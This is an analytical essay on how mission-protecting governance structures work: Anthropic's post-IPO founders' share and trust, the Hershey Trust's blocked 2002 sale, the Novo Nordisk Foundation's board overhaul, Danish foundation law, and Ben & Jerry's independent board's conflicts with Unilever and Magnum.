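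The answers to these questions should be in the trust agreement, but it is unclear from the coverage whether Anthropic published it as an exhibit to the filing. US securities rules require companies to attach their charter and most important contracts, so the listing was a natural occasion to publish it. For more on the rights of each share class, Anthropic refers investors to the "Description of Capital Stock" section of the registration statement.

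Anthropic has also considered what would happen if the Class T stock passed to someone not bound by the company's mission. Directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", according to KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). This would protect the mission much less than the trust does, because directors can easily satisfy a PBC's duty to balance profit with the mission. If the stock kept its voting rights, its new owner could elect a board majority that cared little about the mission but made decisions carefully enough to defend them in court.

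### When the founders leave

Anthropic's founders' share has no time limit, as Legal 500 notes, whereas some companies give their founders extra votes that expire after a fixed number of years. It ends if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition period then begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it, according to Libnanews. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

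If a founder left on 1 January 2030 and only two remained, for example, the 90 days would end on 1 April 2030 and the transition on 25 June 2031. The share would apparently keep its votes until the transition ended. The two remaining founders would have to agree on how to use them, or the Class A holders would in effect decide. While there were still three founders, any two could have directed a majority of the general vote.

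The coverage does not make clear what "eligible" means. If founders must still work at Anthropic to be eligible, the chief executive could shrink the group by dismissing other founders. A board led by the trust's directors could do the same, and could end the founders' share altogether by dismissing enough of them.

Once the founders' share is gone, Class A holders will elect the three stockholder directors and decide general matters. The trust will keep its right to elect the other four directors, provided the Class T share still exists. Mergers and most charter changes would also need the public stockholders' approval, so thezvi somewhat overstates the trust's power in expecting it to run Anthropic from then on. thezvi also expects the founders' share to last well beyond the point when Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If that is right, the founders will still hold it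 when the company makes the decisions it created the trust for.

When the founders' share ends, the board will also split into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms, KSL.com reports. With seven directors, the groups would probably have two, two and three members, so an investor with a majority of the votes for every seat would need two annual elections to take control. No investor can take control while the trust elects four of the seven directors, so the staggered terms mainly protect the company if the trust's rights have also ended.

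The change might also weaken the trust, because under Delaware's default rule, directors with staggered terms can be removed only for cause. A charter can make an exception, and Anthropic's may do so, since the company describes the trust as generally able to remove its directors. Without an exception, the trustees might have to wait up to three years to replace a director who had done nothing seriously wrong but no longer served the mission.

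### An executive on the nominating committee

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose or recommend candidates for a company's board. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half of the voting power to elect directors. According to KSL.com, Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating and corporate governance committee.

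Accounts differ on why Anthropic qualifies for the exemption. KSL.com and UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report on the prospectus, say it qualifies through the trust's right to elect most of the board. Legal 500 says it qualifies through the founders' share, which Anthropic planned to issue immediately before the offering so that the exemption would apply from the start. The trust is more likely the basis, because both news reports drew that explanation from the filing. If Legal 500 is right, the exemption should end with the founders' share. But if the trust is the basis, Anthropic could keep executives on the committee after the founders lose their special vote.

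The committee seat matters most for the three directors whom the trust does not elect. Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board, can help select those candidates and then, as one of the seven founders, help decide how the Class F share votes on them. The exemption is legal, and many founder-controlled companies use it. But an independent committee would have given someone other than the founders a say over these seats.

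### Did the founders protect the mission or weaken their overseers?

The founders had good reason to worry about going public. The trust could protect a majority of the board, but it had no vote on mergers, stockholder proposals or the other three seats. Dario Amodei owned only about 2 percent of Anthropic before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Without supervoting shares, the seven founders together would have had about 22 percent of the general vote after the listing. Large investors could have outvoted them, and under the 2023 terms a big enough majority of stockholders could have changed the trust.

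Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal interest in a high share price, although a higher price would give them more to donate. No founder controls the share alone, whereas the stock market listing of Elon Musk's SpaceX concentrated power in Musk.

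On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its AI systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes make this promise easier to keep, since investors cannot replace them for keeping it, but the votes do not oblige the founders to keep it.

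Investors in a PBC already had less legal power than those in an ordinary company. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026), a Delaware judge ruled earlier that year that a PBC up for sale need not get the highest reasonable price. The board could therefore have refused a high bid from a reckless buyer without the founders' help. But the listing made it easier for stockholders to sue over how directors balance profit and mission, since about 18,000 shares would be enough at the opening price.

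The founders arguably gained a check on their own overseers, because they are the managers whom the trust's directors are supposed to hold to account. Dario Amodei is chief executive, Daniela Amodei is president, and the other five have senior jobs such as chief science officer and head of interpretability research, which studies how AI models work internally. The six other founders may also be reluctant to vote against Dario Amodei because he runs the company where they work.

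Anthropic could have protected itself from investors without giving its managers this much power. For example, it could have attached the 50.1 percent to the trust's share, or limited the founders' votes to mergers and hostile bids. The first option had drawbacks. The trust has often been short of trustees and now lacks a specialist in AI safety, which the founders have worked on for years. Giving nearly all the votes to a body that chooses its own members would also have left almost nobody able to correct it if it drifted. But managers are poorly placed to correct the trust, because trustees who do their job well may have to oppose them.

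The trust's three appointees could probably have blocked the founders' share if the board voted on it that summer and all three opposed it. A Delaware company cannot create a new class of stock without its board's approval, and the three made up half of the board at the time. The chief executive's tie-breaking vote does not apply when he has a conflict of interest, and Amodei clearly had one because he was among the seven beneficiaries. The three directors may have thought the share was good for the mission, or may not have wanted a fight just before the listing. How they voted is not public.

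On the whole, the founders' share protects the trust from investors better than the 2023 terms did and does not let the founders choose the trust's directors. Its main danger is the reported override. If thezvi is right, trustees who wanted to dismiss Amodei would need to keep enough employees on their side to stop the founders from abolishing the trust's powers. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all of the staff sided with the chief executive within three days. They could only threaten to resign, whereas Anthropic's employees may have a formal vote.

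## Foundations that own companies: the Hershey Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation

Anthropic's trust began in 2023, and the OpenAI Foundation has held its present powers only since October 2025. Charities have controlled some other large companies for decades. Milton Hershey gave his chocolate company to a trust in 1918, and a foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. Both companies' founders died long ago, and overseers who never met them now decide what the founders' wishes require.

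Neither charity exists to keep a dangerous product safe. But they show how overseers behave over several generations, and how well governments correct them.

### A school that controls a chocolate company

Milton and Catherine Hershey, who had no children, signed a deed of trust in 1909 for a boarding school near Milton's factory in Pennsylvania, to serve "poor, healthy, white male orphans". After Catherine died, Milton gave the trust almost everything he owned, including company stock worth $60 million (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*). The trustees openly amended the deed to remove the racial restriction in 1970 and to admit girls in 1976, so these changes are not drift.

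The Hershey Trust Company is the trustee of the Milton Hershey School's trust, and its directors also run the school. Hershey left the trust company's stock to the school's trust, so the trust owns its trustee and no outside stockholder elects the directors. The directors choose their own successors. In January 2026, Milton Hershey School (2026) announced that the two boards had elected three new members.

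The trust can control Hershey without owning most of it, because some of its shares carry extra votes. In 2002 it held 31 percent of the common stock and 77 percent of the votes (Los Angeles Times, *Hershey Trust Decides to Kiss Off All Bids*). By 2016 it held about 30 percent of the shares and 81 percent of the votes (DuVall 2016, *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption*).

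Foundation-owned companies are rare in the United States, partly because federal tax law limits how much of a business a private foundation can own. Klick and Sitkoff note that the Hershey Trust would exceed that limit if the law classed it as a private foundation.

### The attempted sale of 2002

In 2002 more than half of the trust's money was in Hershey stock, so a bad decade for one company could have hurt the school. The trustees wanted to spread the risk, as the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general had reportedly urged them to do in December 2001.

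On 25 July 2002 the Wall Street Journal reported that the trustees planned to sell the company. Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 that day, but residents and workers were horrified. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor, and both he and his opponent opposed the sale. Fisher asked the local court that supervises trusts to stop the trustees from agreeing to any sale until it had considered the matter. According to Levy's *Attorney general urges judge to block Hershey Foods sale*, he warned of a devastating loss of jobs and tax revenue.

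Fisher's main witness was Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of Hershey. He testified that a buyer would probably cut duplicate jobs first and then close the less efficient factories, starting with the nearly century-old one in Hershey. The trustees replied that the deed gave them full power over investments and named the school as the trust's only purpose. They argued that the public benefits from a charity when it achieves its purpose, and has no claim on the wages or taxes its investments produce.

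Judge Warren Morgan sided with Fisher on 4 September. He held that an attorney general may ask whether a trustee's decision would harm the public even if the deed allows that decision. He also doubted that Milton Hershey would have wanted the sale, since Hershey had kept the trust in control of the company until he died in 1945 and had put the factory, school and trustees in one small town. By 2002 only four trustees lived nearby. Morgan added that Pennsylvania did not require older trusts to diversify, and that the school had never been short of money.

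The trustees met on 17 September to consider the bids. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion and promised to keep the local factories open. The trustees' chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. After ten hours, the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject every bid. The trust company's president said they had decided on financial grounds, with the court case "in the back of people's minds", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet*.

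An appeals court upheld the injunction the next day. Colins (2002) wrote for the majority in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* that Morgan had apparently reasonable grounds for a temporary order. The majority did not decide whether an attorney general can block a lawful sale to protect the public. Judge Pellegrini dissented because he thought Fisher was acting as an extra trustee. He argued that an attorney general's power over a charity must be tied to what its founder wanted, and that Fisher should have waited until there was an agreement to challenge.

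No court settled this question because the trustees had dropped the sale, but the legislature largely settled it in November 2002. Under the new law, charitable trustees had to consider how their investment decisions would affect a community that depended on a business they owned. Before selling control of a listed company that a founder had given them, they had to notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees. If the attorney general objected, the trustees had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale was necessary, for example to avoid harm to the charity's purpose.

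That November, Fisher announced that the seven trustees who had voted to continue with the sale would step down and that four people from central Pennsylvania would join the board. The remaining trustees had already promised not to sell control without the court's approval, Just Food reported.

### Did the attorney general defend the school or the town?

Klick and Sitkoff estimated what Fisher's intervention cost using an event study, which estimates how a share would have moved with the market on a given day and attributes the rest of its movement to the news. They found that announcing the sale raised Hershey's value by more than 25 percent and that cancelling it lowered the value by nearly 12 percent. They estimated that blocking the sale destroyed roughly $2.7 billion of stockholders' wealth and cost the trust about $850 million, or about $67,000 for each resident of Hershey.

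The $850 million is good evidence that the trust gave up money it could have had for the school. It is weaker evidence for Klick and Sitkoff's other inference, that the trustees had been managing Hershey badly, because buyers usually pay a premium for control of well-run companies too. It is weaker still as evidence for their claim that society as a whole was worse off, because part of the stockholders' gain would have been someone else's loss if Wrigley had overpaid or had recovered the price by dismissing workers.

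It is also uncertain whether much of the money would have been spent on children. In 1999 the trust's officers told Morgan's court that they had saved about $750 million in income, more than the school would ever need. They wanted to spend some of it on an institute to study the problems of needy children, but Morgan refused because the founders had not intended one. In 2005 the trust was worth $8.8 billion, and the school served about 1,400 children, no more than in 1963. An attorney general concerned with the mandate might have asked the trustees why they did not admit more.

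Fisher's arguments suggest that he was mainly protecting the town. He conceded in his appeal brief that diversifying would be desirable for the trust, and said only that it did not need to do so within days or weeks. Most of his case concerned employees and the community, which the deed does not name as beneficiaries. During the campaign he ran television advertisements claiming to have saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs, but he lost the election by almost 10 percent.

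The best defence of Fisher is Morgan's point about the founder's intent. Milton Hershey cared about his town as well as the school, and set up separate charities for its residents. A sale could not be undone, so it was reasonable to pause and ask whether he would have accepted one. But Hershey knew how to restrict trustees in a deed, and he let them invest as they saw fit. The pause was still defensible, but the later statute went much further by making the trustees justify putting the school first.

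Brody warns in *Whose Public?* that charities may become less willing to take risks if they give in too quickly to state demands about matters that are theirs to decide. Under state pressure, the Hershey trustees gave up the sale before the court had ruled on whether they were allowed to sell, and those who wanted to continue were soon off the board.

The outcome did not protect local jobs permanently either. In 2007, while the trust still controlled the company, Hershey announced layoffs, domestic plant closures and a new factory in Mexico. The trust continued to resist deals, and Fortune (2016) reports that it thwarted one with Cadbury in 2007 and another in 2010. A $23 billion bid for Hershey from the snack maker Mondelez also failed in 2016.

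### Pay, property and repeated settlements

Fisher's office was much less forceful about how the trustees handled the school's money. The school's alumni association had complained since about 1990 that the trust was diverting resources from needy children. The attorney general's office investigated, partly at the association's expense, and agreed with the complaint. A series of settlements followed.

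| Year | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The alumni association's complaints | The trustees accepted rules against conflicts of interest |
| 2003 | The trustees and the attorney general's office revised the 2002 agreement | The revision essentially rescinded it |
| 2013 | An investigation of board pay and the purchase of a golf course | The office cleared the trustees of breaching their duties but required changes |
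| 2016 | An investigation of whether the trustees had kept to the 2013 agreement | Five trustees had to leave, and the board accepted term limits and pay caps |

The alumni association sued to restore the 2002 agreement. An appeals court voted four to three to let the case proceed, but in a 2006 decision reproduced in FindLaw's *In re*, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the association had no standing because its members had graduated and no longer stood to gain or lose anything from the trust. The judges called the association's concern real and commendable, but thought it should take its complaint to the attorney general. The complaint was about the attorney general's office's own actions, so the association, which had prompted the investigation and knew the school well, had no remedy when the office backed down.

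The Nation's *Hershey's Charity for Children Became GOP Slush Fund* presents the 2006 golf course purchase as one of many favours to prominent Pennsylvania Republicans, and argues that the party's hold on the attorney general's office had kept the charity from being held accountable. Party ties may have mattered, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because Kathleen Kane, a Democrat, became attorney general in January 2013 and settled within five months. Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees* reports that her agreement cleared the trustees of breaching their duties. In a statement published by PR Newswire, the trust defended the purchase as right for the school's long-term future.

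Three years later Kane's office was investigating again. Board disputes had become so serious that the trust spent $4.2 million on internal legal investigations, according to an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Fortune's *Hershey Trust Reform Deal Is Announced By Pennsylvania AG* (2016) reported that the 2016 agreement forced out several trustees, including two who had served since 2001 and a chairwoman who had joined in 2003.

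According to the attorney general's press release, which FOX43 (2016) published, the 2016 agreement normally limits trustees to ten years, with up to one more in exceptional circumstances. The trust company's directors receive basic pay of $110,000 a year, or at most $80,000 if they also serve on the board of the chocolate company or its sister resort business. No more than three trustees may sit on the chocolate company's board at once. The attorney general must receive 30 days' notice of each new trustee, including any relationship to existing trustees, and of any property deal worth more than $250,000.

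An official can check most of these rules with a calendar and a list of payments, without judging anyone's motives. But the agreement leaves the overseers free to choose their successors, and requiring notice does not give the official a veto. The agreement also does little to ensure that the trust helps as many children as it can afford to. The trustees must report each year on the students they admit and try to recruit people who know about children at risk. The three members who joined in January 2026 were an investment risk manager, the co-president of a technology distributor and the head of a health insurer. None was a specialist in caring for or teaching children, though all three may be good trustees.

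Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School* explains that the 2016 announcement came from Attorney General Kane's office and not from her personally because she had lost the right to practise law while under indictment for leaking grand jury information and lying about it. A jury soon convicted her, and she resigned. Some critics doubted that the new terms would work any better. They told the Philadelphia Inquirer that questionable spending had continued after both earlier settlements, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust* (2016).

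Hershey's overseers drifted from their mandate mostly in small, personal ways, through high pay, long tenure and questionable deals, while the school stayed open and the trust grew to about $12 billion. The trust had enough money for them to serve the mandate tolerably and still benefit personally. Outsiders could more easily prove what a trustee earned than that the school should have been twice as large.

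### Novo Nordisk's foundation replaces the company's board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk but controls about 77 percent of the votes. It holds all of the company's A shares, each of which carries ten times as many votes as a publicly traded B share. The foundation's purposes under its charter are to provide a stable basis for the business and research of the Novo companies and to support science and humanitarian causes. The company's success is therefore part of the foundation's mandate, whereas the Hershey Trust's deed treats the chocolate company only as an investment.

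In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground in the American weight-loss drug market to Eli Lilly and sellers of cheaper copies. The company replaced its chief executive that summer. In October it announced that its chairman, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave because they could not agree with the foundation on the board's future.

The departing directors and the foundation both wanted new board members, but they disagreed about how many and how fast. The directors had proposed adding people with particular expertise and keeping some existing members for continuity, while the foundation wanted a more extensive change. The foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who was Novo Nordisk's chief executive until 2016, criticised the old board for responding too slowly to problems in the United States.

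The foundation held 77 percent of the votes, so it could not lose. In November 2025 an extraordinary shareholders' meeting also made Sørensen chairman of the company. He plans to stay two to three years to support management through the restructuring, according to *Norwegens Staatsfonds enthält sich bei Wiederwahl von Novo-Chairman* (Chopping, 2026).

The foundation did use its power. It removed most of a board within weeks of a disagreement, and neither staff nor investors forced it to back down. It had advantages that OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. It gave reasons any investor could understand, and it had a replacement ready who knew the company. It was also trying to make the company more profitable, so employees with shares had little reason to rebel. An oversight body that dismissed directors to slow a company down could not count on staff and investors to react as calmly.

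Sørensen chairs both the foundation and the company, which weakens the foundation as a check. If his strategy fails, the foundation's board will have to decide whether to remove him as the company's chairman, and he will lead that discussion. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned 1.6 percent of the company, abstained when shareholders elected him in November and announced that it would abstain again in March 2026, citing concerns about shareholder protection. The argument for the arrangement is that a foundation whose chairman is inside the company learns of trouble early, and that two or three years is a short time, though nobody outside the foundation can hold him to that limit.

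The foundation and the company have long drawn on the same people. Sten Scheibye, a former head of the medical device maker Coloplast, has chaired both (Grønnemann, *Sten Scheibye indstiller karrieren som formand*, 2026). The overlap extends to other Danish foundations. In November 2026 Novo Nordisk's outgoing finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, accepted the job of running the Lundbeck Foundation, which controls another drug company (B.T., *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*, 2026). Such people know the industry well but may find it awkward to be strict with former colleagues.

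Sørensen had promised to add expertise in medicine and marketing to the company's board, and the nominations in early 2026 fit that promise. The company nominated Jan van de Winkel, who runs the biotechnology firm Genmab, and Ramona Sequeira, a former executive at Takeda and Eli Lilly, according to insider.gr's *Η Νovo Nordisk ενισχύει το Δ.Σ της με δυο βετεράνους της φαρμακοβιομηχανίας*. By then Novo Nordisk's shares had lost 49 percent in a year, but the old board had been in charge for most of that time. A drug company's results depend on research and pricing decisions made years earlier, so it is too soon to judge whether the foundation was right.

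### How Denmark supervises its foundations

So many Danish foundations own businesses that Denmark has a separate law for them, the Act on Commercial Foundations. Once a founder has given assets to a foundation, no one can take them back. A foundation has no owners or members who could vote out its board. Most boards choose their own successors, but the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, a learned society, appoints the board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer Carlsberg.

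The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, does some of the work that stockholders do in a company. A foundation needs the agency's permission to change its charter or to make any extraordinary transaction that might prevent it from following the charter. The agency can order an investigation, dismiss a board member who is unfit or has seriously neglected the job, and appoint members if the foundation fails to do so.

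The law also limits self-dealing. A foundation may not make grants or loans to its own board members, and may pay them no more than is usual for such work. If their pay is too high, the agency can reduce it. Pennsylvania's attorney general had to negotiate with the Hershey trustees to get similar limits.

The agency checks whether a foundation obeys the law and its charter, not whether the board makes wise decisions. Even if the old directors had a better plan, that alone would not have given the agency grounds to stop the Novo Nordisk Foundation from replacing them.

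A separate committee issues recommendations on good foundation governance, and a foundation must follow each one or explain publicly why it does not. One recommendation is that members of a foundation's board should not also sit on the board of a company it controls, unless that company is a wholly owned holding company. Sørensen's appointment departs from this recommendation, but the foundation can keep him in both jobs as long as it gives its reasons, even if no one finds them convincing.

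The Danish officials are not elected, so they have less to gain than Fisher did from a popular fight over local jobs. But they work for a government that also cares about employment and tax revenue, and Novo Nordisk matters far more to Denmark than Hershey does to Pennsylvania. A proposal to sell the company abroad would put them under much the same pressure.

### What research on foundation-owned companies has found

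Most of the research on foundation-owned companies comes from Denmark, which has many of them and good company records. The economist Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has led much of it.

A 2004 study by Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared listed Danish companies on risk-adjusted stock returns, accounting profits and market value, and found that foundation-owned companies did no worse than others. This surprised economists, because a foundation's board members have no money of their own at stake and no owner can dismiss them. Klick and Sitkoff's reasoning about Hershey implies that such companies should be badly run.

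*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn, examined time horizons using data on a broad set of Danish companies, most of them unlisted. Foundations kept their companies longer than other owners did. Their companies also changed managers less often, borrowed less, survived longer, and scored higher on an index of long-term decision-making. In a separate study, Børsting and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies had better reputations, paid their employees more and kept them longer.

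Some of these results can be read in more than one way. Managers who stay a long time may be planning patiently, or the foundation may be too passive to dismiss them. Low debt helps a company survive a bad year, but it can also mean the company passes up good investments.

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, and Thomsen studied more than a hundred Danish companies to learn why some foundation-owned companies do better than others. They built an index of "managerial distance", which measures how separate a foundation is from the company it owns. Sharing board members or a chairman reduces the distance. Companies at a greater distance from their foundations tended to be more profitable. They suggest that overseers who are separate from the company judge it more as an owner would and get less caught up in running it.

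This finding counts against Novo Nordisk and its foundation sharing a chairman, and against OpenAI's overlapping boards. But it is a correlation, and a foundation may step back because its company is doing well and send in its own people when the company is in trouble, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025. Companies with close ties to their foundations would then look worse even if the ties were helping them.

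Selection is also a problem for the research on survival. Suppose 100 founders each start a company, half of the companies fail within twenty years, and some of the founders whose companies survived then retire and give them to foundations. The donated companies will look unusually durable compared with all 100, even if foundation ownership does nothing for them. Researchers can compare companies of the same age, size and industry, but they cannot easily allow for the character of a founder who chooses to give a healthy company away. Foundations whose only company went bankrupt may also have closed and disappeared from the data.

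The research measures profit, debt, staff turnover and survival, none of which shows whether a company kept to a public mission when doing so was expensive. A company could last for a century, treat its employees well and still sell something harmful. The Danish foundations also seldom had to choose between their companies' commercial success and their mandate, because a charter like the Novo Nordisk Foundation's makes that success part of the mandate.

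An oversight body with a safety mandate may have to damage the company it controls, by delaying a product or giving up a market. The Danish companies show that a controlling foundation can last and need not ruin the business, but they provide almost no evidence on whether its overseers would accept a large loss for the sake of people outside the company. The nearest case is Hershey, where trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer under pressure from a court, a politician and angry neighbours, and the school they were supposed to serve got nothing in return.

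## Boards that depend on a parent company: Ben & Jerry's and Meta's Oversight Board

The Hershey Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation hold enough votes to decide who runs the companies they control. The independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's have no such votes, and neither does the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Both bodies rely on money and written promises from the company they check or its parent.

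### What Unilever promised in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to campaign on political causes as well as to sell ice cream. When the multinational Unilever bought the company in 2000, they said they would have preferred to stay independent but believed Unilever would expand their social mission (Food Online, 2000).

Ben & Jerry's kept a separate board even after Unilever's American subsidiary became its only stockholder. The merger agreement, an exhibit to the *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022), gave that board 11 seats.

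| Seats | Who chooses the director |
|---|---|
| Seven independent directors ("Class I") | The independent directors already in office |
| Two "Class M" directors | Meadowbrook Lane, an outside company |
| One "Class U" director | Unilever |
| The chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of the board |

Directors serve one-year terms, and the section that sets out these seats doesn't limit the number of terms. Unilever must elect the candidates each class names. It must remove an independent director if most of the independent directors ask it to in writing, and it "shall not otherwise remove" one. The independent directors were therefore a self-perpetuating body, although they owned no part of the company.

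The agreement gives the board "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. A majority of the board can stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if it reasonably decides the step would damage the brand's essential integrity. Unilever has primary responsibility for finance, operations and everything else, and makes the final decision on the annual business plan.

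This division left two weaknesses. The chief executive has to carry out the board's wishes but depends on Unilever for the job. And the agreement does not specify who decides questions that belong to both sides. Refusing to sell ice cream in a particular place, for example, could be seen as a matter of social mission or of operations.

The agreement also required Ben & Jerry's to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, a minimum that rises with inflation and sales. The board divides this money and can give some to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate charity, as long as the Foundation's trustees do not disparage the company and Unilever finds any new trustee reasonably satisfactory. From 2010, ten years into the agreement, this funding also depended on whether Unilever found the Foundation's activities and performance "reasonably acceptable".

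Food Online reported in 2000 that two board members could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. These were probably the two Class M directors. Both seats seem to have been empty by January 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) described a board that had consisted of six independent directors and two people linked to the parent.

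### Ice cream in the West Bank

For about twenty years the board used its powers with some success. It kept a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, open, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards excluding genetically modified ones, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The Foundation and the former independent directors wrote this brief for their lawsuit against Unilever, so it gives one side's account.

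In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American state pension funds sold Unilever shares or cut other ties with the company, and investors sued Unilever for not warning them of the decision, which Ben & Jerry's board had made a year earlier. According to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*, the judge ruled that Unilever had no duty to disclose the vote because it kept operational control over whether the boycott went ahead, which would mean that the board's vote alone could not stop the sales.

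Unilever had already acted on much the same view. On 29 June 2022 it announced that a third party would sell the ice cream in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's (2022) objected in a complaint the following month that the independent board had not consented. The merger agreement supported this objection, because it expressly lets the board prevent a few acts, and licensing the trademark is one of them. But a judge refused to block the deal while the case was pending, and the two sides settled that December without undoing it.

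Under the settlement, Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority, to give $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and to support Palestinian almond farmers with $2 million a year for at least ten years. The settlement relied on new promises from the company that the independent directors had accused of breaking its earlier ones. The directors later alleged that Unilever had not paid $2.5 million of the donations or the money for the almonds.

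### Blocked statements and a new chief executive

The next dispute was over what Ben & Jerry's could say in public. In December 2023, according to the Foundation's brief, the board and the company's managers wanted to call for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza. Unilever threatened to dismantle the board and sue individual directors if they published the statement, and it blocked three more statements related to Gaza within six months. In January 2025 Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, stopped a post for Inauguration Day because it mentioned Donald Trump.

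The independent directors had sued Unilever again in November 2024. The brief alleges that ter Kulve told the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, David Stever, "You need to fix your board" and threatened to dismiss him if its members did not change. In March 2025 Unilever told the board it was replacing Stever and gave it four days to respond. The agreement lets Unilever choose and remove the chief executive, but only after consulting a committee in good faith. Unilever had announced its decision before the committee existed. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reported that Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said Stever had resigned voluntarily.

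No court has decided whose account of these events is true. But even if every quotation in the brief is accurate, the threat to Stever was to use a power that Unilever had. A chief executive who knows the parent alone can dismiss him has a strong reason to follow its wishes, whatever rights the board has on paper.

Unilever also ordered an audit of the Foundation, the first in 24 years, and held back most of the money due in May 2025 until the audit was over. According to the brief, the audit found no wrongdoing, but Unilever never handed over the report and threatened the Foundation's future funding unless Mittal, who was also one of its trustees, left.

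### Magnum's new rules

Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, with ter Kulve as chief executive. According to the brief, Magnum had told investors that the spin-off would not change the special governance of Ben & Jerry's.

Nine days after the separation, Ben & Jerry's announced a nine-year limit on board service and reaffirmed that directors must follow Magnum's code of business integrity. Mittal had joined the board in 2007 and chaired it since 2018, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s ousts board chair Mittal* (2025). Because the limit counted years already served, she lost her seat at once, and two other members, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson, had to leave by the end of the year.

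The three remaining independent directors had until 23 December to complete training, accept the new limits and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge", as Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025) reported. By late January, all six independent directors had gone.

Before the purge was complete, the independent directors nominated Chris Miller to fill a seat. Miller had worked at Ben & Jerry's for 17 years and led its social mission work. According to the brief, Magnum's chief executive called the appointment "excellent news", but days later the company refused to seat Miller, citing bylaws that it had amended after his appointment and applied retroactively.

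Magnum seems to read the merger agreement as meaning that a director who fails an eligibility rule has not been removed. The former directors reply that this amounts to removal. The text favours them, since it forbids the parent to remove an independent director unless the others request it, and that ban would protect directors very little if the parent could write new qualifications at will. The agreement does bar "Ineligible Directors" from the board, but it treats this as a term with a fixed definition. Magnum has a stronger case for its code of conduct, because the directors had to follow Unilever's code from the start. That would justify asking them to sign a similar one, though not necessarily one that gave Magnum control over their personal phones and social media, as the brief alleges Magnum's code did.

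### The judge narrows the case

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that neither the independent directors nor the Foundation had the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, even over the appointment and removal of directors. He did not find that Unilever had behaved properly.

Castel acknowledged that the board's authority over parts of the business was "in tension" with the limits on the directors' power to sue, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). But he read the agreement as a complete list of the board's powers, and the list did not include suing on the company's behalf. His reading is natural if the drafters gave two particular directors a right to sue, as the report from 2000 suggests, because they evidently knew how to grant that right and did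 not give it to every director.

The directors had argued, correctly, that this interpretation would make their rights depend on Unilever policing itself. The agreement protects Ben & Jerry's mission, but the parent controls the company and will not let it sue the parent. DairyReporter noted that Magnum welcomed the removal of Ben & Jerry's from the case and said the brand was thriving.

The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over the missed payments. Magnum replaces Unilever as the main defendant. The eligibility claim matters most because a win might restore the board's old way of choosing its members, though it may come too late to restore the board itself.

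Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors, Michael McAfee, Eva Schulte and Nora Benavidez, a civil rights and free speech lawyer. An executive search firm had helped to find them. Under the merger agreement, the independent directors choose new independent directors, but none were left. For the brief period before the merger took effect, a separate clause let the other directors fill the seats if this happened. The section on the permanent board has no such rule, presumably because nobody in 2000 expected all seven seats to be empty.

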